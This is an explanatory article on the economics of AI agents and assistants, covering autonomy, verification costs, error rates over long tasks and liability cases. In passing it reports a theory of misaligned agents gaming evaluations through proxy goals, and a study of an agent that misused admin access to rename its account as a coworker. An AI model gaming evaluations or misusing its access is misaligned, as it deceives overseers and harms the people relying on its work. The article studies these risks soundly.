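# Market demand for narrow autonomous agents and general-purpose assistants

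## What is being bought, and how could demand link autonomy, generality and horizon?

Businesses and individuals buy AI in two broad forms. A specialised agent, which sellers also call a vertical agent, handles one job or serves one profession, and does much of the work without human intervention. It might settle refund requests for a shop or assemble the paperwork for an insurance approval. A general assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini helps with almost any kind of work, but usually one request at a time and under the user's direction. Most products of both kinds run on a large language model, a system trained on a great deal of text, which developers connect to tools such as a web browser, customer database or code editor.

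The word "agent" does not distinguish these products very well. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition among researchers. Leading companies also differ, with OpenAI emphasising independence in completing tasks and Anthropic emphasising the model's control over its own steps and tools. Two products called agents may differ in how often they stop for approval (autonomy), what they can work on (generality) and how long a job they can complete (horizon).

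Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, expect market forces to drive the design of agents, and leave it to economists to work out which kinds firms will build and sell. If buyers who want longer tasks done will also pay more for less supervision, and still more for breadth, competition will tend to produce systems that are general, autonomous and long-running. If not, narrow unsupervised products could continue to sell alongside broad supervised ones for a long time.

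### Autonomy, generality and horizon

Autonomy is how much a system decides and does without a person's approval. An outsider can judge it from a product's permissions, which determine what actions the system may take and which of them need approval. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades autonomy by the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the system for help. The user is a collaborator who shares the planning and the work at level 2, a consultant who supplies preferences and expertise at level 3, an approver at level 4, and an observer at level 5. The paper's main claim is that developers choose the level separately from the model's capability. For example, they can require a very capable model to consult its user before every action, or let a weak one do a simple chore unattended.

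*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied this scale to 30 prominent products as of the end of 2025. It placed chat-first assistants at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents, which click through websites for the user, at levels 4 and 5. Command-line coding agents required approval before editing files or running commands, whereas several browser agents required it only for risky steps such as logins and payments.

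Generality is how many different kinds of task a system can do or is permitted to do. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposes a scale that runs from mastery of one task, such as a single game, to the full range of human cognitive work. The scale rates ability, but for a product on sale the permitted range often matters more. That range is visible in the tasks the seller supports, the tools and databases the seller connects, and the requests the product refuses.

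Horizon is the length of the task a system carries through before handing the work back. It can be measured by the number of steps, the running time, or the time a skilled person would need for the same job. These measures can differ widely. An agent might take 200 steps and twenty minutes to do a job that would take an engineer a day. Measurements of coding agents' horizons mostly use human time, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest using it as a proxy for the complexity of a system's goals.

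Horizon and autonomy are separate properties, though they are easy to confuse because a pause for approval looks like handing back finished work. An agent that spends a day rebuilding a program but asks permission at every file edit has a long horizon and low autonomy, while a spam filter has a short horizon and high autonomy. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the builders of 86 systems in live or pilot use during 2025, and found that 68% of the systems with an answer ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. That person may have been approving one step of a longer job or receiving finished work, so the figure does not separate autonomy from horizon. Using it to measure both would make them perfectly correlated by construction.

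Autonomy and generality can vary independently. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored four systems from 0 to 5 on several dimensions. Waymo's self-driving car got 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality, while ChatGPT-3.5, the chatbot of 2022, got 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, a later system, beat ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy and goal complexity but tied with it on generality. These scores are two researchers' judgements of four systems, all now old, so they are weak evidence of how often the dimensions vary independently.

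### A general model inside a narrow product

Customers buy a product, which consists of a model (the trained AI system) together with its tools, permissions and limits. A very narrow product can contain a general model, and in practice this seems to be the normal arrangement. Of the 20 deployments that Pan and colleagues studied through interviews, 17 used closed models from the leading developers, and 14 used models with no further training for the job. The engineering around the model made these products narrow. Sixteen of the 20 followed a workflow that the builders had set in advance. For example, one that prepares insurance approvals for clinicians always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks.

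So a product's generality is partly a commercial decision, as Feng and colleagues say of autonomy. The builders in the interviews deliberately restricted their agents, giving up capability for control, and the survey's research prototypes ran for many more steps than its deployed systems. This suggests that raw model ability was not the only limit on autonomy. The model may still have been part of the reason, since the builders set their limits for the sake of reliability, which depends partly on the model. The sample also drew disproportionately on the researchers' professional networks, and models have improved a good deal since.

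Four typical products show how the dimensions can combine. The placements are illustrative, and real products in each row vary.

| Product | Autonomy | Generality | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | High up to a set sum; a person decides above it | Very low: one task | Short: minutes of a clerk's time |
| Legal research tool | Low: a lawyer reads the result before relying on it | Low: several tasks, one profession | Medium: perhaps hours of a lawyer's time |
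| Coding agent | Adjustable: from asking at each edit to running freely | Medium, and wider than it looks | Long: hours or more of an engineer's time |
| Chat assistant | Low in ordinary chat, higher in its agent modes | Very high | Short per reply, longer in research modes |

The last two rows are hard to classify. Staufer and colleagues excluded narrow coding tools such as GitHub Copilot but included Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because a system that can write and run code can use it to do many other kinds of work. They also found that a single chat interface may range from answering questions at level 1 to taking actions on the web at level 4. It makes sense to classify such products by mode, or even by individual task, rather than by brand.

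The refund agent has high autonomy and almost no generality, and the chat assistant in its ordinary mode is nearly the reverse. If these four were the whole market, more autonomy would seem to mean less generality.

### What a task is worth to the buyer

To see why a buyer would want more of any dimension, it helps to have a simple way of counting. The following is this reference's own device, not an established formula:

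**net value of a task = labour saved − running cost − checking cost − expected loss**

Labour saved is the pay for the human time the system frees, after subtracting any time spent redoing its failures. Running cost is the price of the product or the computing. Checking cost is the time and money needed to find out whether the work is right. Expected loss is the probability of an undetected error multiplied by what it costs whoever must pay for it.

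In an invented example, a refund request costs a shop $3 of a clerk's time. An agent can handle it for $0.20 but gets 2% of cases wrong, and each mistake costs $40. If nobody checks its work, the net value per request is 3 − 0.20 − 0.80, or $2.00. If a supervisor spends $0.50 of time on each case and catches three quarters of the mistakes, the expected loss falls to $0.20 and the net value rises to $2.10, leaving aside a few cents of rework, so checking is slightly better. If the error rate halves, the agent is worth $2.40 unchecked and $2.20 checked, and the shop should remove the supervisor. If each mistake costs $200 instead, the shop should keep the supervisor at either error rate.

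In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) give a full mathematical treatment of a calculation closely related to this one. Their worker chooses how often to hand a task to AI and how hard to check the result, weighing the benefit of success against the loss from failure and the costs of doing, checking and redoing the work. They prove that a tiny difference in the worker's ability to spot errors can switch the best choice from doing the job by hand to delegating all of it, with or without a check. The theorem concerns a single rational worker, but it is a reason to expect autonomy in the market to change in sudden jumps. They also show that a worker who bears little of the loss may rationally delegate more than the employer would like, so the calculation must always specify whose gains and losses it counts.

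### When would demand raise two dimensions together?

Economists call activities complements when doing more of one raises the return to doing more of another. *Complementarities and Systems* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1994) uses this idea to explain why the practices of Japanese firms worked well together but worked badly when other firms adopted them one at a time.

Suppose a firm would pay $10 a month for a coding tool that handles short tasks and needs approval for every step. It would pay $14 if the tool didn't need approval, $13 if the tool handled long tasks but still needed approval, and $25 for both changes. Dropping the approvals is then worth $4 on short tasks and $12 on long ones, so autonomy and horizon are complements for this buyer. If the firm would pay only $15 for both changes, dropping the approvals would add just $2 on long tasks, and the features would be substitutes, even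 though the firm values both.

The relation is symmetric. In the $25 case, longer tasks are also worth more without approvals ($11) than with them ($3). With three dimensions, it is enough to check each pair while holding the third fixed. Two complementary improvements can be worth buying together even when neither is worth buying alone, as would happen here if each cost the firm an extra $5 a month.

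Demand pushes two dimensions up together if, for the same underlying model, raising one increases what buyers will pay for more of the other.

Demand for a longer horizon may or may not raise demand for autonomy. A person who must approve every step cannot leave a long task running and do something else, so fewer approvals ought to make long tasks more valuable. But unreviewed errors can cause further errors, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes a small conceptual model of this. Let *a* be the share of actions that nobody reviews, *c* the cost of reviewing one action, *h* the expected harm from an unreviewed action before any spread, and β the rate at which earlier unreviewed errors cause new ones. The expected cost per action is then (1 − *a*)*c* + *ah*(1 + β*a*). When *c* is greater than *h*, the share that minimizes this cost is *a* = (*c* − *h*)/(2β*h*),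 up to a maximum of 1. If *h* is 80% of *c* and errors do not spread, the buyer should review nothing. If β is 1.5, the best unreviewed share drops to about 8%. If errors spread more in longer tasks, a longer horizon should make buyers want less autonomy. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) adds that longer and more complex tasks are harder for people to audit. Buyers who skip the audit on such tasks therefore save more but also lose more.

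It is no clearer whether demand favours generality. Long jobs tend to involve several kinds of work, which favours breadth. But a broad system that acts unsupervised is harder to test in advance and to restrict with permissions than a refund agent with a spending limit.

### Why a joint rise would not settle it

If next year's products are more autonomous, more general and longer-running than this year's, either joint demand or a change in supply would explain it. A better model makes fewer errors on every kind of task, so sellers can relax approvals, widen the range of tasks and lengthen jobs all at once, even if buyers value each improvement separately. Such a change in supply is likely because nearly all the products that Staufer and colleagues indexed ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. One upgrade can therefore change much of the market in the same month.

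Bundling is another possibility. A subscriber who wants only a good chatbot may get an autonomous browsing mode in the same package. The purchase then shows very little about what the subscriber would have paid for browsing alone, and even less about whether one feature made the other worth more.

Differences among buyers can produce the same pattern. Gentzkow (2007), in *Valuing New Goods in a Model with Complementarities*, studied readers of print and online newspapers in Washington, DC. In the raw data the two looked like strong complements. Once he allowed for some people liking news more than others, they looked like substitutes, and he estimated that the online paper had reduced print readership by 27,000 a day. Firms with good engineers and an appetite for new technology may likewise buy agents that are both more autonomous and longer-running, even if neither feature makes the other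 more valuable.

Lists of agents can also mislead. Staufer and colleagues included a product in their index only if it had at least intermediate autonomy, pursued goals over several steps and handled general-purpose work. These criteria suit their purpose of documenting the most consequential systems, but they exclude the refund agent and the legal research tool. Because the products were chosen for being high on all three dimensions, the index can't be used to tell whether those dimensions go together.

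Better evidence would need a change that directly affects only one dimension. Athey and Stern (1998), in *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design*, show that several common statistical tests for complements can all be biased in the same direction when the unobserved benefits of each practice are correlated across firms. Their remedy relies on outside influences unrelated to those benefits. One example might be an insurer suddenly requiring human sign-off on payments. If its customers then also stopped paying for longer tasks, while similar firms with other insurers did not, autonomy and horizon would look like complements.

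An experiment could answer this faster. It would need people to price four versions of the same kind of work: short and long, each with and without approvals. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz et al., 2026) surveyed 289 American adults on how much of various everyday tasks they would hand to an AI system and what they would pay for an automated version. In about 66% of the usable written answers, respondents wanted help or collaboration, and in 48% they wanted the system to do the work itself, with many wanting both. But the study chose its 45 scenarios to cover daily life, not to vary the properties of a task one at a time, and each respondent priced a single automated version of a task.

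## How does the cost of checking work limit autonomy and horizon?

Delegating work saves no time if checking it means doing it again. A reader can check a chat reply at a glance, but a specialist may need most of a day to check a long market study, and might as well have written it. The time spent checking limits autonomy because each approval requires someone to check the work. It also affects horizon, because a buyer has to decide whether to check a long job along the way or only at the end.

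### Two costs and four zones

Catalini, Hui and Wu, in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give every task two costs. The cost to automate is what an AI system needs to do the task. In the simplest version it equals *i*/*K*, where *i* ranks tasks from 0 (easiest to automate) to 1 (hardest) and *K* stands for computing power and reusable knowledge. As *K* grows, this cost falls for every task. The cost to verify depends on people:

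**cost to verify = wage × feedback delay ÷ experience**

Feedback delay is the time it takes to find out whether a result is good, which is milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture capital investment. Experience reduces the cost of checking because an expert can often foresee the outcome, but experts also earn more. If someone with twice the experience earns three times the wage, their check costs 50% more. The paper predicts a similar increase in the most advanced fields.

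A firm automates a task when automating it costs less than the wage, and checks the work when checking costs less than the firm's verification budget, the most it would pay for a check. These two conditions divide work into four zones.

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

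The verifiable share is the proportion of all tasks in the safe industrial zone. More computing power moves tasks from the bottom row to the top, but not from right to left. It may even push them to the right, because people learn to check work by doing the routine tasks that AI takes over. According to the theory, chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code found users first because people could check the output in seconds.

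The verification formula is open to question because it charges the whole feedback delay at the expert's wage, even though an investor does not spend seven years checking one investment. Catalini, Hui and Wu reply that someone remains accountable for the result throughout. That is a good reason to count the risk, but charging for the whole delay makes almost any task with slow feedback look impossible to check, even if an expert could catch most of the errors by reading the work.

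### When does skipping the check pay?

Suppose a task takes a worker an hour and is worth $60. Checking the AI's version costs $10 if it is a programming task with good tests, and $45 if it is research that the reader must mostly redo. Before errors and running costs, the AI saves $50 on the programming task and $15 on the research.

Now suppose the AI gets 10% of both tasks wrong, an undetected error costs the firm $300, and a check finds every error, after which a worker redoes the task for $60. A check then saves the firm an average of $24, because it replaces a $30 expected loss with $6 of expected rework. Checking the programming task costs only $10, so the firm does it, which makes the task worth $44 instead of $30. Checking the research task costs $45 and would reduce its value from $30 to $9, so the firm skips the check.

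Catalini, Hui and Wu expect many firms to take this step, and the arithmetic supports it within limits. If an error in the research cost more than $510, the firm would pay for the check. If the check cost $58 and an error cost $1,000, the firm would do better to have people do the work. So firms don't always give a task to an unsupervised agent when it is cheap to automate and expensive to check.

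As with the refund agent, better AI makes skipping checks more attractive even if checks get no more expensive. At a 2% error rate, checking the research is worthwhile only when an error costs more than $2,310. Huang and colleagues find the same effect in a general model, where the gain from checking is proportional to the AI's error rate. If accuracy rises from 65%, the value in their example, to 95%, the same check brings one seventh of the gain. They also cite research in which people scrutinised AI output less when the work was complex or time was short, the same conditions that make errors more likely.

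Whether any of this is harmful depends on who pays for the errors. If each error does $300 of damage and the firm bears all of it, skipping the check on the research is the best choice for everyone. If each error does $900 of damage and the firm still pays only $300, unchecked work loses society $30 per task, while checked work would gain it $9. The firm still has no reason to check, because its own gains and losses are the same as before. In Catalini, Hui and Wu's theory, the firm weighs its spending on checks against only the losses it bears, and if it bears none, it spends as little as it can. Law, contracts and insurance determine how much of the loss the firm bears.

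*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) suggests that prices partly restrain misaligned AI agents. In its theory, agents divert some of a firm's computing capacity from useful work to a proxy goal, such as passing an evaluation without solving the problem. As useful AI work becomes scarcer, firms hire fewer people and wages fall, so each remaining unit of useful AI work earns more profit. This limits the diversion, because the agents' objective also includes profit. But firms ignore their own effect on the risk of a loss that hits everybody. A small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can therefore raise welfare, which broadly agrees with Catalini, Hui and Wu. Adding verification while keeping capacity the same may not help, because it raises wages and makes useful AI work less profitable. The theory has little bearing on ordinary mistakes,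 such as a failed attempt at debugging, because it does not count them as diversion.

### What builders did in 2025

The best evidence on what firms do with work that is hard to check comes from Pan and colleagues, who collected their data between April and November 2025. The data include 20 interviews and 306 valid survey responses, 86 of which concerned deployed systems across 26 fields. They found that 68% of systems ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, including 47% that ran fewer than five. To check outputs for correctness, 74% used human evaluation, 52% used another language model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules.

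Respondents could skip any question, so only 60 answered the one on steps and 31 the one on evaluation. Sampling error alone gives the two headline figures margins of roughly 12 and 15 percentage points. The paper describes the 74% as depending primarily on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several methods, so the figure counts everyone who used human evaluation at all. It includes both testing during development and review of live work.

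The sample is also biased towards the researchers' own contacts, so it isn't a cross-section of industry. The interviews began with large technology companies and stayed concentrated in the Americas, and the survey went out through Berkeley events, a meetup and social media. Pan and colleagues present the results as qualitative evidence, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

In the interviews, coding was a rare case in which compilers and test suites could check work quickly. The team behind an insurance-approval agent learned of mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays for patients. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore without constraints, and it did so inside a sandbox, an isolated copy of the real system, with rigorous automated tests. This is consistent with the idea that easy checks permit autonomy, though one team is weak evidence. The teams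 attributed their step limits to complex problems, unpredictable plans and slow responses, so the effort of checking is at most part of the explanation.

When checks were expensive, most of these teams limited what the agent could do rather than skip the checks. Six teams allowed their agents only to read data, so an agent investigating an outage could propose a fix but an engineer had to carry it out. Three kept agents in sandboxes. Of the surveyed systems, 52% served the firm's own employees, where mistakes do less harm and someone can step in. These measures limit the harm from an error, which can make a light check good enough. The four zones leave out this option because they classify whole tasks, not how much of a task the agent may do.

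The survey could also have missed the most relevant firms, those that run agents unchecked, because they have little reason to volunteer for an interview about reliability. Later usage data from Claude Code cover only coding, and no similarly broad survey seems to have repeated the questions with 2026 models. It is therefore unclear whether limits of about ten steps are still typical.

### Check every step, or only the result?

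Take a task of 20 steps that would occupy a person for an hour. Checking each step takes a minute, so checking them all takes 20 minutes. One check of the finished result takes 8 minutes, but if the result is wrong, the person must redo the task, which takes 60 minutes. If each step is right with probability *r* and errors are independent, the expected cost of checking only at the end is

**8 + 60 × (1 − *r*²⁰) minutes**

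When each step is 98% reliable, a third of the results are wrong and checking only at the end takes about 28 minutes, so checking every step takes less time. Checking at the end takes about 19 minutes at 99% reliability and about 14 at 99.5%. The two methods take the same time at about 98.9%.

For tasks of other lengths, suppose that the times for checking and redoing the work grow in proportion to the number of steps.

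| Reliability of each step | Cost of end-checking 20 steps | Longest task for which end-checking is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 28 minutes | 11 steps |
| 99% | 19 minutes | 22 steps |
| 99.5% | 14 minutes | 44 steps |
| 99.9% | 9 minutes | 223 steps |

Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a buyer should leave uninterrupted. More reliable steps can therefore raise autonomy and horizon together, even if the buyer's preferences stay the same.

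With the same numbers, autonomy and horizon are complements, meaning a longer task makes autonomy worth more, only if the model is reliable enough for the task's length. At 99% reliability, replacing step checks with one final check saves about 3 minutes on a 10-step task and 1 minute on a 20-step task, but adds 16 minutes to a 40-step task. Autonomy becomes less valuable as tasks grow past about 11 steps. At 99.9% reliability, the same change saves about 6, 11 and 19 minutes. Two buyers with the same checking costs could therefore prefer different ways of checking a 40-step task if one has a slightly better model.

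As a compromise, the person can check every five steps, taking two and a half minutes each time, and redo only a block that failed. The expected time at 99% is about 13 minutes, less than with either of the other methods. A product with moderate autonomy may therefore be the quickest to supervise, and not just a stage on the way to full autonomy.

These calculations assume that checks find every error, that one bad step spoils the result, that errors are independent, and that checking each step creates no rework. The first three assumptions need evidence. The last hardly matters, because redoing a step takes about three minutes, so at 98% reliability rework would add little more than a minute to the total.

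### How errors build up over a long task

If errors are independent and equally likely throughout a task, doubling its length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed this as a first approximation for data from METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete.

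Ord withdrew it in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A more flexible curve fitted the data better and showed every model's failure rate falling as the task went on. He also warned that two curves with a similar fit differ by a factor of 20 in their estimates of the task length that an agent completes 99% of the time. A buyer who wants to stop checking the agent's work needs to know that length.

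The fall in the failure rate may not be real. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same curve. The agent fails the hard tasks early, so the longest runs are mostly on easy tasks, and the average failure rate seems to decline. When he reanalysed METR's repeated runs of the same tasks, he found no evidence of a decline within tasks, and found signs of a rise for some leading models. That reading requires the early steps of a long task to be as easy as the same steps in a short one.

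Zhao tested this requirement on two small open models with chains of simple arithmetic. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step task. gpt-oss-20b did 31.5 percentage points worse on its first 48 steps when the task continued to 96. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seemed to account for most of Qwen3-8B's drop and about half of gpt-oss-20b's. Qwen3-8B also completed the whole 48-step task about 50 percentage points less often than its results on the first half would predict if its failure rate had stayed constant.

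If agents at work behave like this, their reliability on short tasks overstates their reliability on long ones, and checking only at the end costs more than the table suggests. However, the problems were artificial, and the models had no tools and were far from the strongest available. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct 24th value and set the second half as a new task, its error rate fell back to about the short-task level. A check halfway through may therefore prevent later errors as well as catch earlier ones, if the agent can start afresh from the verified result.

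Errors that cluster in certain runs have the opposite effect. Suppose steps are 100% reliable in half of the tasks and 96% reliable in the other half. The average is still 98%, but 72% of 20-step tasks succeed instead of 67%, and end-checking takes 25 minutes instead of 28. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, treats independent errors as a useful baseline, not a confirmed law, and concludes that long runs tend to either go fine or derail completely. But a derailed run may do more damage than an hour of rework can repair.

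Agents also fix some of their own mistakes, so one bad step does not always spoil the result. *ReflectPO* (2026) measured how often Qwen3-8B does this on two sets of tasks that require many exchanges and tool calls. Between 79% and 96% of runs contained an error. The model recovered from about 19% of its faulty steps, but it corrected every error in only 14% of the runs with errors.

Early checks are useful because faults often occur well before they cause a visible failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) traced the causes of 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run. Someone checking a fifth of the way through would have had a chance to catch about half of these faults before most of the work was done. Anthropic's Claude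 annotated the traces, which came from public collections, so current products may show a different pattern.

An agent may not have to start over after an error. *AgentRewind* (2026) presents software that returns an agent to an earlier checkpoint, and reports higher success rates on long tasks with several models. But Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

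Some effects also outlast the run. Wang and colleagues describe an agent, logged into a company chat as an administrator, that had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner a question. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Redoing the task would not change the account's name back. Checking work only at the end is much safer for an agent that drafts code, which has no effect until someone accepts it, than for one that sends messages or moves money as it goes.

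### Can AI do the checking?

Catalini, Hui and Wu call it an illusion that verification costs would fall with the price of computing if a second AI system could check the first. If both systems miss the same errors, firms will record more work as verified while more errors go undetected. The argument depends on how much the systems' errors overlap, and they assume a large penalty for this overlap without estimating it.

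The research task from earlier shows how much overlap a buyer can accept. Suppose an AI judge costs $1 per result and sends the most doubtful 20% to a person, whose check costs $45. Checking then costs an average of $10 per result. If that 20% contains 70% of the errors, each task is worth about $37, compared with $30 unchecked and $9 with a person checking everything. If it contains only 30% of the errors, each task is worth $27, and the firm would do better without the judge. The judge has to flag about 42% of the errors to cover its own cost and that of the human reviews.

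All the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed that used AI judges also had experts review the results in which the judge had low confidence. In some systems, experts also reviewed a random sample of the rest. This sample is essential because only it can reveal errors that both the agent and the judge miss.

A judge could plausibly catch many errors. In 72% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. In their assessment, independent judges reading this evidence could have caught most of the failures, but nobody tested such judges on these runs. Even when something flagged a problem, as happened in 31% of the failed runs, the response never fixed the fault. Because the sample included only failed runs, these figures leave out any run in which a warning prevented failure.

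An AI judge is likely to help most when it is much stronger than the agent. *ReflectPO*, for example, used GPT-5.6 Terra to find mistakes made by the far smaller Qwen3-8B. A firm that already gives the work to the best model it can buy has no stronger model to check it. The firm can still give the judge different information, such as test results or the original documents, which may help more than using a different brand of model. The evidence so far supports using AI judges to ration human checking, but is too thin to support replacing it.

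### Why cheaper checks do not bring breadth

The cost of checking work links an agent's autonomy to its horizon, and whether the two increase together depends on the agent's reliability and on a cheap final check. It does not link either one to generality in this way, because most checks work for only one kind of task. A program's test suite cannot check a sales forecast, and neither can a tool that confirms legal citations. Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams, 15 of which had no benchmark, meaning a set of test tasks with known answers. The other five had built one but could not easily reuse it elsewhere, and in regulated fields collecting and labelling the data took months. Firms can often keep their existing checks when they lengthen a task but must usually pay for new ones when they add a new kind of task, which favours agents that do long jobs in a narrow field.

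Companies that sell general assistants avoid the expense of checking by leaving it to the user, who knows what they asked for and can often judge a short answer in seconds. This works for almost any subject, but not when the answer is a week's research or a series of actions the user never saw. Easy checking therefore makes both broad products with short tasks and narrow products with long tasks practical.

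Coding agents come closest to combining the autonomy of narrow agents with the breadth of general-purpose assistants. Their tests can show that a program runs as specified. But if the program analyses a company's customers, someone still has to judge whether the analysis makes sense, and the tests don't reduce that work.

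## How does liability for errors shape what an agent is allowed to do?

A firm has a financial reason to check an agent's work only if it would have to pay for the errors. When an agent makes a mistake, a court might make any of four parties pay: the firm that deployed the agent, the vendor that sold it, the developer of the model inside it, or the user who gave the instructions. If none of them has to pay, the injured person bears the loss.

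Most claims are for breach of contract, negligence or product liability. In a contract claim, the injured party argues that the other side broke a promise, so the claim works only between people who made an agreement with each other. In a negligence claim, the injured party argues that someone who owed them a duty of care caused the loss by failing to take reasonable care. Under product liability, a manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful.

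If a shop's agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer has a contract with the shop, and the shop has one with the vendor. The model's developer may have a contract only with the vendor. The shop therefore pays first, then recovers whatever its contract with the vendor allows. Astris Law's *AI agent liability* warns Australian businesses that a vendor's terms do not bind their customers or a regulator. Those terms usually shift the risk of the agent's outputs onto the business using it.

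Private instructions to the agent may not protect the shop either. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a business may have to honour a promise its representative had no permission to make, if the business led customers to believe the representative could make it. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies this doctrine to chatbots. If the shop tells its agent never to offer more than 10% off and the agent offers 30%, a court would ask whether a reasonable customer would have believed the agent could make that offer. A customer who had tricked the agent into making it would have a weaker case.

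### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake concerned a bereavement fare. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for flights from Vancouver. The chatbot replied that travellers could apply for the reduced fare up to 90 days after the ticket was issued, but it also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow applications after travel. Moffatt booked both flights at full price, applied within a week and spent months asking for the money. An airline employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada still refused the refund.

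In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had carelessly given misleading information to a customer who reasonably relied on it. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

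The ruling does not bind other courts, and Air Canada's defence was poor. The airline did not explain how the chatbot worked and relied on contract terms without producing them. A firm that put a clear warning beside its chatbot might do better. Still, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons expects courts to hold businesses responsible for the chatbots they offer to consumers.

As far as the decision shows, the chatbot only answered questions, and it caused a loss because Moffatt acted on the answer. A firm can therefore reduce its risk by not letting an agent move money, but it may still have to pay for what the agent tells people.

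### When an agent acts on someone else's system

A more recent case concerned an agent's actions on another company's website. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser with an assistant that can find products on Amazon for the user. Amazon relied mostly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal anti-hacking law. It won a preliminary injunction in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the injunction on 4 August.

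Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains the court's reasoning. The law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court read "whoever" to mean a person. It considered the assistant a tool and held that the user accessed the site, because the user's own browser communicated with Amazon. The court stressed that it was not creating a general regime for agents, and it left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service by contract. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026).

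The ruling may influence how vendors build agents, although it is not about errors. It depended on Perplexity's servers never contacting Amazon directly, and the court left open whether a more autonomous agent would be treated differently. This gives vendors a reason to run agents in the user's browser, under the user's direction. An agent that works overnight on the vendor's servers would have a weaker claim to the same protection. Calling the agent a tool also tends to shift responsibility to the user, who may know little about what it did.

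Vendors cannot always avoid liability claims. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that a job applicant could pursue discrimination claims against Workday, whose software screens applicants. The judge accepted that the company might count as an agent of the employers using the software. The ruling did not decide whether any discrimination had occurred.

### What changes in the EU

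The *EU Product Liability Directive* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. It classes software as a product, including AI systems and cloud services, and treats developers as manufacturers. An injured person does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless, but must still prove a defect, the damage and the link between the two. A court will presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

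Some of the provisions fit autonomous agents well. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes. The manufacturer cannot make a defective product safe just by adding warnings, and it cannot use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person. If a vendor builds a defective model into its agent, the injured person can claim from both the vendor and the model's developer.

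However, the directive covers few of the losses that business agents usually cause. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. The directive excludes property used exclusively for work and any data used for work. It also excludes purely financial loss, so it would not have helped Moffatt. Nor would it help a company that relied on a bad legal opinion or a shop whose agent paid the wrong refunds. It could help someone whose assistant deleted their family photographs, if recovering them cost money.

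The directive is therefore likely to matter more for general assistants sold to consumers than for most specialised agents sold to businesses. Under the directive, a product's safety depends partly on its reasonably foreseeable uses, and an assistant for almost any task has far more of these than a refund agent. The directive may also affect actions more than answers. It does not count information as a product, so it might not cover a chatbot that gives bad advice, even though it covers an agent that acts on the same advice.

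An injured person generally cannot rely on an EU directive against a company until their country has passed a law to implement it. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by about August. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), but Austria's still had no government bill on 4 December. If vendors gave consumer agents less freedom in Germany than in Spain, that would be evidence that liability limits autonomy, but most vendors will probably sell the same product across the EU.

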